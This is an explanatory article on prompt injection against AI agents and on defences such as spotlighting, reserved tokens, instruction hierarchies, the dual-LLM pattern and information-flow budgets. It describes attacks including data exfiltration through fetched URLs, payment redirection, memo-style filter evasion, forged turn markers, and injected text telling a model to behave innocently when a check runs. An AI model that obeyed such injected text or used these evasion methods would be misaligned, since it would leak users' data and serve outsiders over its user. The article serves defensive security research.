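# Defending AI agents against prompt injection by separating instructions from data

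## How prompt injection works against AI agents

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes instructions into text that the model will process, and the model follows them as if they came from the person it is meant to serve. An attack on a chatbot usually produces a bad answer. The harm can be greater with AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses or carries out actions through tools such as an email account, a web browser or a payment service. An agent that reads a stranger's email may carry out instructions the stranger wrote in it.

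Some developers try to make the model, or a second model, recognise and ignore hostile instructions. Others assume that some hostile instructions will get through, and design the surrounding system to limit the damage. They may keep instructions and data in separate channels, use different models for planning and reading, restrict where information can flow, or withdraw tools once the agent has read something a stranger may have written.

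### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces more tokens. To make an agent, a developer writes a program that runs the model in a loop. The program combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request into one sequence and gives it to the model. If the output names a tool and its arguments, the program makes that *tool call*, a request to an outside service, for example to send an email or fetch a web page. The program then adds the result to the sequence and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces an answer for the user.

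*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a small example of prompt injection. Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her private account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, which this task does not need. An attacker sent the email and included an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's site with Alice's account number at the end of the address.

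When the agent reads the email, the program adds the whole message to the sequence that already holds Alice's request and her account number. The model computes its next output from the whole sequence. If it follows the attacker's instruction, it outputs a call to the fetch tool with the account number in the address. The program makes the call because it is well formed and the agent is allowed to use the tool. The attacker's server receives the account number as part of the request. The model can then write an ordinary summary for Alice.

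Prompt injection works because instructions and data reach the model in the same sequence of text. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *AgentDojo* that language models work directly on text and have no formal way to tell the two apart. A developer can mark a passage as untrusted, but the mark is only more tokens, and nothing forces the model to follow it. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reports on a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, who said that there is still no reliable way to enforce a privilege boundary between the developer's instructions, the user's query and the content an agent retrieves.

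### Whom the agent should obey

Only the user who makes the request and the developer who wrote the program are allowed to give the agent instructions. *Untrusted content* is any text or image that someone else may have written. It includes most of the material that makes an agent useful, such as incoming mail, web pages, shared files, product reviews and comments in a code repository. An attacker carries out an *indirect prompt injection* by placing instructions in such content, and a direct one by typing them into the conversation. The attacker in Alice's case needs only her email address, not a password or access to her computer.

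Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though researchers often study them together. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes prompt injection as an attack in which an outsider turns the system away from what the user wants, usually harming the user.

Attackers already use the technique outside research laboratories. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. In the same month, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

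### Three harms

An injection can make the agent do something the user never asked for. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which a user wants to know about urgent emails. A fake marketing message in the inbox tells the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline, although the attack leaks no data.

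In Alice's case, the attack leaks private data. For this to happen, the model must have access to the data, and some tool call must be able to send it somewhere the attacker can see. An email tool can do this. A tool that seems only to read the web can too, because the address of the page it fetches can contain the data.

An attacker can change the agent's answer or the arguments of a tool call without causing an extra call. Suppose the email is a bill and Alice tells the agent to pay it. She has authorised a payment, but the attacker's text may change which account receives the money. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a user who wants a hotel recommendation, where one listing contains text telling the model always to choose that hotel. A defence that blocks every unexpected tool call would protect Alice's account number, but it would not prevent the manipulated hotel recommendation.

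The victim may not notice the attack. Most people look only at an agent's final reply, and Dziemian and colleagues point out that the log of its tool calls is usually too long and complex to inspect. In most of their scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the reply gave no sign of it.

### AgentDojo

The usual test for defences is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four working environments, or task suites, filled with invented data. Each suite has legitimate requests, called user tasks, and attackers' goals, called injection tasks. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same suite.

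| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, car hire) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

One banking test, for instance, pairs a user who wants to pay a bill stored in a file with an attacker who wants the agent to send them as much money as possible. The attack text appears in content that the agent has to read to do its job, in a place where an outsider could plausibly have put it. After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated environment to see whether the bill is paid and whether the attacker has the money. The scoring doesn't use a language model because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model judging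 the results.

The benchmark measures attack success rate and utility. *Attack success rate* is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. *Utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes. Researchers report utility both with and without an attack, and a run under attack counts only if the agent completes the user's task with no malicious side effects. Neither measure means much alone. An agent that refuses every tool call has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. A weak model may also look safe because it fails at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Among 2024 models, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack.

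The best agents of that year solved less than 66% of the tasks even with no attacker present, and the attacks succeeded against them in less than 25% of cases on average. In the Slack suite, however, where outsiders control much of what the tools return, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time.

AgentDojo is still widely used. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) applies it to 13 models from six providers. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900 pairs.

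### Why filters and trained refusals give no guarantee

Defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks can fail against an *adaptive* attacker, who revises the text in response to the defence until something works. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against such attacks. They used programs that proposed texts, scored the results and improved on the best ones, and they also ran a contest in which more than 500 people tried by hand. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. Against the adaptive attacks, most of the rates rose above 90%.

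Two of the defences rely on the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting uses delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Reminding the model of the user's task does not help against a common trick, which was to present the malicious step as something the agent had to do before it could finish that task.

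Training the model to resist injections worked no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of injections, followed 2% of the stock attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues had seen the same pattern in image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks does not carry over to new ones.

Filters are classifiers, separate from the agent, that try to catch suspicious text. Three of the four that the group tested let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. One successful attack was written as an office memo saying that a new company policy required staff to log any calendar change by deleting a certain temporary file. The wording is harmless, and some offices might have such a rule. Whether the agent should follow it depends on who wrote it and with what authority, which a classifier cannot determine from the text.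 A classifier could catch such memos only by also flagging much legitimate mail.

The MELON defence runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless summarising task the second time. If the same tool call appears in both runs, the untrusted text probably caused it. The automated search for attacks got past MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked. With that information, it succeeded 95% of the time, using text that told the model to behave innocently when its task was to summarise.

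The study's conditions favour the attacker, who has ample computing power and, when attacking the filters, a program that receives the classifier's confidence score. Two of the twelve defences mainly target jailbreaks, and the benchmarks differ, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. Someone who sends Alice a single email is in a much weaker position than the study's attacker. But security engineers normally assume that an attacker knows the design and can practise on a copy, and that seems right to me for a product anyone can buy.

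In an earlier test with similar results, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tried, each more than half the time. Nasr and colleagues still see a use for filters, which are easy to install and stop careless attackers. But no filter or trained refusal guarantees protection, because each depends on a model responding correctly to text that an adversary wrote and can keep rewriting.

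### Current models

Newer models resist injections better, at least per attempt. In a competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, because contestants could see the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. However, attacks kept succeeding at a steady pace throughout the contest, and some strategies worked across several model families.

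Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition, has repeated it several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had few failures when attacks came directly through chat and more when they came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

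Even when each attempt is unlikely to work, an attacker who can try many times may well succeed. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker with 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but repeating them still raises the attacker's chances. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts, so results from one setting are a poor guide to another.

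Scores for resistance to prompt injection also become outdated quickly. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier automated attacks never succeeded against two GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra, while a better-trained attacker succeeded within ten tries in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra.

### What a benchmark of known attacks cannot show

Alice needs to know that no email, however worded, can make her agent give away her account number. A benchmark measures only the share of tested emails that succeed, so even if none do, an attacker may succeed with an email nobody has tested. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo with this problem in mind. Because it is easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack, they made the benchmark extensible so that others could add attacks aimed at each new defence. Better attacks make the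 test harder, but Nasr and colleagues hold that passing even the hardest test does not prove a defence is secure.

A benchmark covers only the situations its designers built. The original AgentDojo gives the agent one task at a time and then resets. It would not detect an injection that tells the agent to wait until the user makes a request involving the tool the attack needs, though such an injection could work on an assistant that keeps earlier emails in its context.

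Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, argues in *Prompt injection* (2025) that a defense needs a guarantee, not just a good score. In application security, he writes, "99% is a failing grade" because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%. A guarantee that covers every possible email has to rest on something the email cannot influence, such as ordinary code that refuses to fetch the attacker's page whatever the model outputs.

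## Separate channels for instructions and data

Telephone and database engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. *In-band signalling* sends commands through the same channel as the content, while *out-of-band signalling* gives commands a separate channel that the people who supply the content cannot reach. Telephone companies moved their commands to a separate network, and database programmers got the same protection without one. It is much less clear whether a language model can have a separate channel for commands.

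### Tones in the telephone line

From the 1940s, AT&T automated long-distance calls in North America with audible tones. The lines between exchanges carried both the callers' voices and the tones that controlled the equipment. A steady tone of 2,600 hertz meant that a line was idle, and pairs of other tones stood for the digits of a telephone number. The equipment responded to a tone regardless of who had produced it.

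Callers learned to use this to avoid paying. A caller dialled a free number, which the local exchange recorded as free, and then played a 2,600 hertz tone into the mouthpiece. The far exchange acted as if the caller had hung up, while the local exchange kept the line open. When the tone stopped, the far exchange prepared for a new call, and the caller could play the digits of any number. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024), the security writer Bruce Schneier recalls that a toy whistle from a cereal box made the right tone.

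AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but Schneier points out that neither measure dealt with the general problem. Ritchie, Menard and colleagues (1978), in *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*, described signals on customers' own circuits as "susceptible to fraud". They also complained that a call across several links could take 10 to 20 seconds to connect, mostly because of the signalling, and that every voice channel needed expensive equipment at both ends. In May 1976 the Bell System linked exchanges in Madison and Chicago with a new system that sent the control information over data links between the exchanges' computers. Customers had no access to those links, so they could not send control signals by whistling on a line controlled this way.

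### SQL injection

Many databases take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up orders by surname, and its code carelessly pastes whatever the customer types into an SQL command that requests all orders under that name. A customer can type a quotation mark, which ends the surname early, followed by more SQL. The database's parser, which works out the structure of a command from its text, treats the extra SQL as part of the command, so the customer may see everyone's orders.

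A *parameterised query* prevents this. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the surname belongs, and the parser determines the command's structure from that text alone. The surname arrives afterwards as a value to compare with the stored names, so a surname containing SQL matches no stored name. This works even if the command and the surname travel over the same network connection, because the parser has finished with the command before the surname arrives.

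David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that SQL injection appeared in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and is now rare because programmers had a remedy that removed its cause. He warns that prompt injection may never have such a remedy.

### Whether a model can have a second channel

A language model receives commands and data in one sequence, so there is no stage at which it has finished reading the command. Schneier and CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, both compare this to the telephone tones. Schneier adds that a model's data and commands cannot be separated as the telephone system's were, because letting data influence its behaviour is what makes the model useful. Alice's summary has to depend on her email, so the computation that produces the summary must include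 the email.

Developers can still mark which tokens came from an outsider and try to make the model treat them differently. This can fail if an attacker forges the mark, as callers did with the whistle, or if a genuine mark doesn't change the model's behavior. Researchers have made marks much harder to forge but have had less success in making models act on them.

### Spotlighting

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to mark untrusted passages within the text itself. The simplest version of spotlighting places a delimiter, such as a pair of angle brackets, before and after the passage. *Datamarking* replaces the spaces between words with a special character, so that "send the file" becomes "send^the^file". *Encoding* rewrites the whole passage in a code such as base64, which capable models can read. The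 developer's instructions explain the mark and tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text. The defense relies entirely on that explanation and the model's general tendency to follow its developer.

The Microsoft researchers tested these versions on 1,000 documents with a simple injection that told the model to reply with a single keyword. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo complied about 60% of the time when they asked it for a summary. A warning without a mark barely helped. Delimiters halved the rate, datamarking cut it to about 3%, and encoding cut it to zero. But GPT-3.5 Turbo did ordinary tasks much worse on encoded text, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for stronger models. They advise against delimiters because an attacker who learns which ones the developer uses can type them into the email.

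Datamarking is harder to forge, since ordinary code can first strip the special character from incoming text. Google's researchers tested a version that inserted a marker into emails every eight characters, and concluded in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected phrases. If so, the defence worked more by garbling instructions than by separating them from data, and an attacker can look for wording that the model still follows when it is garbled. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, people working by hand found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting.

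### Reserved tokens and training

Chat models' vocabularies also include *reserved tokens*, which are separate from ordinary text and mark where the developer's, the user's or a tool's turn begins. The tokeniser, ordinary software that converts text into tokens, can be written so that it never produces a reserved token from an outsider's text. If an attacker types the characters of a marker, the model then receives them as ordinary pieces of words. This comes close to out-of-band signalling, at least in preventing forgery.

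Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, tested injections that forged a model's own turn markers. They gave each model the same text with the forged markers encoded either as reserved tokens or as ordinary text tokens. Attack success was 39 to 66 percentage points lower with ordinary tokens in three of four families of open models. In the fourth, Qwen3-8B, it was only 8 points lower, because the model recognised the forged turn from its wording as it reasoned. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning, the difference grew to 50 points. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) reports a similar benefit. For some models, a one-sentence warning stopped plain injections but not forged turns, and removing the reserved identifiers stopped the forged turns too.

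A standard tokeniser setting encodes forged markers as ordinary text, but only if the model's configuration declares those markers special. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that for 255 of them, the setting misses the markers around tool output, where an agent reads untrusted content. An attack can still work when forged markers are encoded correctly, because a marker's effect on the model comes from a single vector of numbers that the model learned for it. On Llama-3.1, an ordinary token with a similar vector restored the attack.

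StruQ, SecAlign and *LTBD* (2026) all add training to the marks, out of concern that structure alone does not make a model respect a boundary. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate parts of the prompt and trains the model to obey only the instruction part. SecAlign uses pairs of responses to train the model to prefer the one that answers the user over the one that follows the injection. Both mark the text with tokens and change the model's weights so that it respects the marks. *LTBD* leaves the model's weights alone and trains only the vectors of four delimiter tokens, which mark the start and end of trusted and untrusted text.

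The attacks on StruQ show that an attacker can get round a mark without forging it. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking model to write text for the data part that would make the defended model print a chosen phrase instead of doing its task. The attack succeeded in every case they tested. Most of the attacks imitated a system message in ordinary words, and one included a claim that the output pipeline expected a validation token on the first line. The model followed the text even though it was in the data part. The later MetaSecAlign also failed against adaptive attacks.

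### Instruction hierarchies

*Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes an *instruction hierarchy* as training a model to give the system's text more authority than the user's, and the user's more than a tool's. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. As before, turn markers show which level each piece of text belongs to, and the model learns to respect them through training.

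In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well current models keep to such a ranking. They built 100 scenarios in which a tool's output contains an instruction to make a tool call unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the injected instruction is to record someone's blood pressure. Most of these calls are deliberately harmless, so a model cannot pass merely by avoiding dangerous actions. Automated attackers had up to 320 attempts at each scenario. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

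| Model under attack | Weaker attacker, 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon appeared immune to attacks by Gemini 3.6 Flash, the weaker attacker, but attacks by the strongest attacker, Argon itself, succeeded in a third of the scenarios. The researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model, so the Gemini figures measure the resistance of the models alone. The attackers also had the advantage of receiving a score after every attempt.

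### Separate embeddings

A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. Normally the word "delete" has the same embedding in Alice's request as in a stranger's email. Some researchers separate instructions from data at this layer, for example by adding a fixed vector to the embedding of every data token. Ordinary code adds this vector, and nothing the attacker types can remove it. The model still has to learn from training what the vector means.

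*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a proof that perfect prevention is impossible when instructions and data share embeddings and nothing enforces their separation. The proof has three parts:

- When instructions and data have the same representation, the model cannot reliably recover where a token came from.
- Untrusted text enters the computation that controls the output, because attention, the operation by which each token draws on others, covers all of the text.
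- Finite training cannot certify that a model will treat every wording of an instruction alike, since there are infinitely many wordings.

Separate embeddings address the first part. By themselves they do little about the other two, because the marked tokens still go through the same attention as Alice's request and the training is still finite.

### Why a mark gives no guarantee

The argument against relying on marks alone has two premises and a conclusion:

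1. A mark guarantees protection only if the receiver must honour it.
2. A trained language model is disposed to honour a mark, but nothing compels it to.
3. So the guarantee must come from code outside the model.

SQL illustrates the first premise. In a parameterised query, the parser fixes the command before it handles a value such as a customer's surname, so nothing in the surname can become a command. If the database only usually treated the surname as data, parameterised queries would make attacks rarer but would not rule them out. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) places delimiters and role labels in this weaker category, as useful engineering practices that don't create a hard boundary.

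The second premise rests on how training works: it adjusts the model's weights until the model usually ignores marked instructions in the examples it sees. Marked text can still affect the output, as it must if the model is to summarise email. Because a trained network is a fixed function, someone could in principle prove that a particular network ignores every marked instruction, which would refute the premise for that network. The proof would need an exact definition of ignoring an instruction while still using the information around it, and training provides neither the definition nor the proof.

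The conclusion follows if the protection must cover every possible email. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They group defences by whether they change the model, change its input or enforce rules outside it, and find that the first two kinds generally depend on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee. David C likewise tells designers to concentrate on safeguards that do not use a language model and limit what the system can do.

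*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion with an experiment on chatbots. It describes automated campaigns of 500 rounds in which an attacker messages the model directly and tries to make it disclose protected information. The best defences that relied on the model failed after 247 to 277 rounds. Filtering the output prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. This result doesn't prove that filtering will always work, and checking a chatbot's answers for leaks is simpler than checking everything an agent can do.

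### Undoing any mark

Dongol states the point about marks formally in PlanTERS, a mathematical framework for judging agent designs. A function called *parse* represents how the model reads untrusted text. It returns a tool call if the model would treat the text as an instruction, and nothing otherwise. The framework lets the attacker choose this function, so a proof that covers every choice holds no matter how the model reads the text.

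A second function, *mark*, changes the text before the model receives it. Dongol assumes only that *mark* is *injective*, which means that different texts always have different marked versions. Base64 encoding is an example. The inverse function, written mark⁻¹, can therefore recover the original text.

Suppose that without any marking the model would read the attacker's email as an instruction to fetch a page with Alice's account number in the address. Once the developer adds the mark, the attacker chooses a new reading function, which removes the mark and then reads as before:

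parse′(x) = parse(mark⁻¹(x))

For the marked email, this gives

parse′(mark(email)) = parse(mark⁻¹(mark(email))) = parse(email)

The model therefore requests the same page as before, and the account number leaks no matter which marking the developer chose. The argument does not apply to a marking that is not injective, but such a marking makes some different emails identical to the model, which discards information that Alice may want.

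Dongol also proves that the same agent is secure if the model honours the marking, but the protection then comes from that assumption. Similarly, a program that rewrites emails to remove instructions, instead of marking them, is secure only if the model never reads the rewritten text as an instruction. Someone has to show that this holds, because a model that treated every text as an instruction would defeat any such program.

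### What marks are worth in practice

An attacker like Alice's can choose the words of an email, but training determines how a deployed model reads them. Dongol accepts that a framework in which the attacker makes the model's choices cannot establish how a real model behaves. The proof shows that a mark alone provides no protection, but experiments are needed to measure how much protection training adds.

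The experiments suggest that hardening the model can add a lot of protection. With 150 attempts, the strongest attacker in the Google DeepMind tests beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in 97 out of 100 scenarios and Gemini 4 Argon in 13. Kurakin and colleagues also report that attacks from Gray Swan's public competition succeed less than 1% of the time when reused against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They still advise developers not to rely on hardening alone.

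Lowering the attack success rate helps even if it doesn't reach zero, because an attacker who needs many attempts has to do more work and leaves more traces. David C grants that marking can make injection harder, and recommends that developers log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine the attack. The model's own resistance also matters when the harm involves no suspicious tool call, as with the manipulated hotel recommendation.

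## One model that plans and another that reads

Marking untrusted text protects Alice only if the model ignores any instructions in that text. A developer can instead keep the text away from the model that chooses the actions. If Alice wants a summary of her email, a model still has to read it, and Willison (2023) proposed using a second model for this in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*.

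### The dual-LLM pattern

The *privileged model* takes the user's request, decides what to do and can call tools, but never reads untrusted content. The *quarantined model* reads the untrusted content, has no tools and only returns values. Willison assumes it may "go rogue at any moment". Both can be copies of the same language model, because the pattern depends on what each one receives rather than on how well it resists attacks.

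The third component, the *controller*, is ordinary software. It handles messages to and from the user, runs both models, makes the tool calls and keeps untrusted text in named variables. The privileged model receives only the names. It can have the controller pass a variable to a tool or to the quarantined model, but it cannot read the variable's contents.

Suppose Alice asks for a summary of her latest email, which is the attacker's message.

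1. The controller gives Alice's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model outputs a call that fetches the latest email and assigns it to `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores its text under that name.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1` from the quarantined model.
5. The controller replaces the name with the text of the email and runs the quarantined model on it.
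6. The controller stores the result as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
7. The privileged model outputs a reply to Alice that contains the name `$VAR2`.
8. The controller replaces the name with the summary and displays the reply.

The attacker's instruction to fetch a page reaches only the quarantined model, in step 5. If that model follows the instruction and writes a fetch call, the controller stores the call as text in `$VAR2` and doesn't execute it. The text can't include Alice's account number, because the quarantined model never received it. The attacker can still make the summary false.

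Step 8 can leak data if the quarantined model has read something private. To display an image, the controller has to fetch it, and the image's address can carry data just as the page address did in the original attack. Willison would therefore allow only links to approved sites and images from them. Plain text can also leak data by tricking the user. In one of his examples, the quarantined model encodes everything it has read and tells the user to paste the result into a website to get a funny picture of a monkey.

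### What the pattern guarantees

The agent fixes its *plan*, a sequence of steps with any branches, from the user's request before it reads untrusted content, so that content cannot add an action to the plan. Willison's privileged model picks its steps one at a time, but untrusted content still cannot add an action as long as the model receives only trusted input and variable names. Security researchers use the term *control-flow integrity* for the property that every action the agent executes belongs to the plan.

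Dongol formalizes this design in PlanTERS. The plan is a fixed list of commands. One kind of command, a query, passes stored values to the quarantined model and saves the answer. A function *q* represents the model's answers when there is no attack. An attacker can replace *q* with any other function *q′*, which may use everything the query passes to the model. The agent runs the same commands with either function and only the answers differ, so an injection can make an answer wrong but cannot add a tool call.

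The guarantee depends on three conditions, each of which can fail in practice: the plan comes only from trusted input, nothing unfiltered returns to the privileged model, and ordinary code runs the plan.

If Alice copies a passage from a web page into her request, the privileged model receives it as part of her instructions, and the pattern offers no protection against anything hidden in the passage.

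Developers can also let untrusted text through by mistake, for example if the controller passes the privileged model an error message that quotes the email. Processing the text again doesn't make it safe. If one quarantined model summarises a page and another translates the summary, the translation may still carry the injection, so it must stay in a variable too. Willison worried that every new feature would bring another chance of such a mistake, and called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

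Ordinary code has to run the plan because a model that had read the email could skip or change a step. Dongol's proofs assume that a trusted interpreter executes the commands as written and that every tool call passes through a *monitor*, ordinary code that allows or refuses the call.

### Wrong recipients and leaked notes

Suppose Alice asks her agent to send a contract to the address given in a supplier's email thread. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes how the pattern handles such a task. The quarantined model finds the address, the controller stores it in a variable, and the privileged model calls the email tool with the variable as the recipient. An attacker who can add text to the thread may get the quarantined model to return a different address. The agent still makes the call it planned, but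 the contract goes to the attacker. The privileged model can't detect the change because it never receives the address.

Control-flow integrity therefore doesn't guarantee *data-flow integrity*, the property that outcomes stay within what the user authorised even when they depend on untrusted data. In 2025 Willison added a note to his proposal saying that a Google DeepMind paper had found a potential flaw in it. The paper introduced CaMeL, a more elaborate version of the pattern that also labels values so that a monitor can block a call whose recipient came from an untrusted source.

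Dongol's *Untagged Dual LLM* example shows that the pattern can also leak private data. The plan reads Alice's private notes and the attacker's email, asks the quarantined model for a reply based on both, and sends the reply to the attacker. Let *n* be the notes and *e* the email. The honest answer *q*(*n*, *e*) depends only on the email, so changing the notes would not change the reply. The attacker's email makes the quarantined model quote the notes instead:

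*q′*(*n*, *e*) = *n*

The agent sends the notes to the attacker in the one message the plan contained from the start. This leak requires both that message and the notes in the query.

A developer can give the quarantined model less private data, but some requests need it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider one such task, in which the agent answers an email with whatever information the sender wants, drawn from the user's recent messages. Asking Alice to approve the draft helps only if she can see what is wrong with it, and an attacker can get the model to encode the data in invisible characters. A tampered draft can also contain instructions to her colleagues or a new injection for their agents.

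### How much an answer can carry

The privileged model sometimes needs to know what the untrusted text contains. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) call a task *data independent* if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final response can solve it whatever the data is. An agent that only passes along variables it cannot read can solve only data-independent tasks. For example, it cannot carry out today's items in a to-do app, because the items determine which tools it needs.

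Willison's original proposal allowed one exception to the ban on returning content. If the quarantined model sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it on. Later designs extend this to other restricted types, such as booleans (yes or no) and numbers. Many use *constrained decoding*, which lets the model output only tokens that fit a given format.

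Restricting an answer's type limits how much an attacker can communicate through it. An answer with *N* possible values carries at most log₂ *N* bits. The table applies this to several kinds of answer. The last row assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| Answer from the quarantined model | Possible values | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of three suppliers on file | 3 | 1.6 |
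| One of eight categories | 8 | 3 |
| One of 20 emails, or none | 21 | 4.4 |
| A count from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 |
| A name of 30 letters, digits or underscores | 63³⁰ | 179 |
| Free text of 50 tokens | 100,000⁵⁰ | 830 |

Free text has no small limit on how much information it can carry, since each additional token adds up to 16.6 bits. Even a short string can be enough for an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could safely learn about outside software through a strict description of its functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubted this and offered the 29-character name `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which spells out a command for deleting files.

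Numbers need a limit too, because an integer of unlimited size could encode a sentence at eight bits per character, and so could a long list of small numbers. The attack would work only if the privileged model decoded the sentence and obeyed it.

Small answers also add up. Ten yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 different sets of answers, and a privileged model that asked enough of them could reconstruct the email letter by letter. *Trident* (2026) describes an agent whose monitor tracks how much information the planner could have received. An administrator sets two budgets in bits, β for the answers the planner receives and σ for signals such as whether a query failed. For each answer, the monitor subtracts from β the most information that answer could carry, whatever it turns out to be.

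For example, the planner might receive two answers about a caterer's email: whether it contains an invoice (1 bit) and which of three suppliers sent it (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits). The amount due and a draft reply stay in closed variables and add no bits. The attacker can therefore choose among six combinations of answers (2^(1 + 1.58) ≈ 6).

*Trident* includes a machine-checked proof of the general bound. With the trusted inputs, the models' random choices and the user's decisions held fixed, all possible attacks together can produce at most 2^(β+σ) different *observable traces*. A trace records what the planner proposes, the replies it gets and the calls the monitor executes, but not the contents of closed variables. If both budgets are zero, only one trace is possible, as in the strict dual-LLM pattern, but an attacker could still change the text inside a variable.

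If one answer decides whether the agent pays an invoice or ignores it, a single bit is enough to cause a payment, so the number of bits doesn't measure the harm. *Branch steering* is an attack that uses a false answer to send the agent down a harmful branch of its own plan.

### Three agents with restricted types

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model return integers, decimal numbers, booleans and choices from a fixed list. They argue that none of these can express an instruction, and they cap the length of lists to stop attackers from encoding text in them. To test this, they built three agents for tasks that require the privileged model to know something about the untrusted content.

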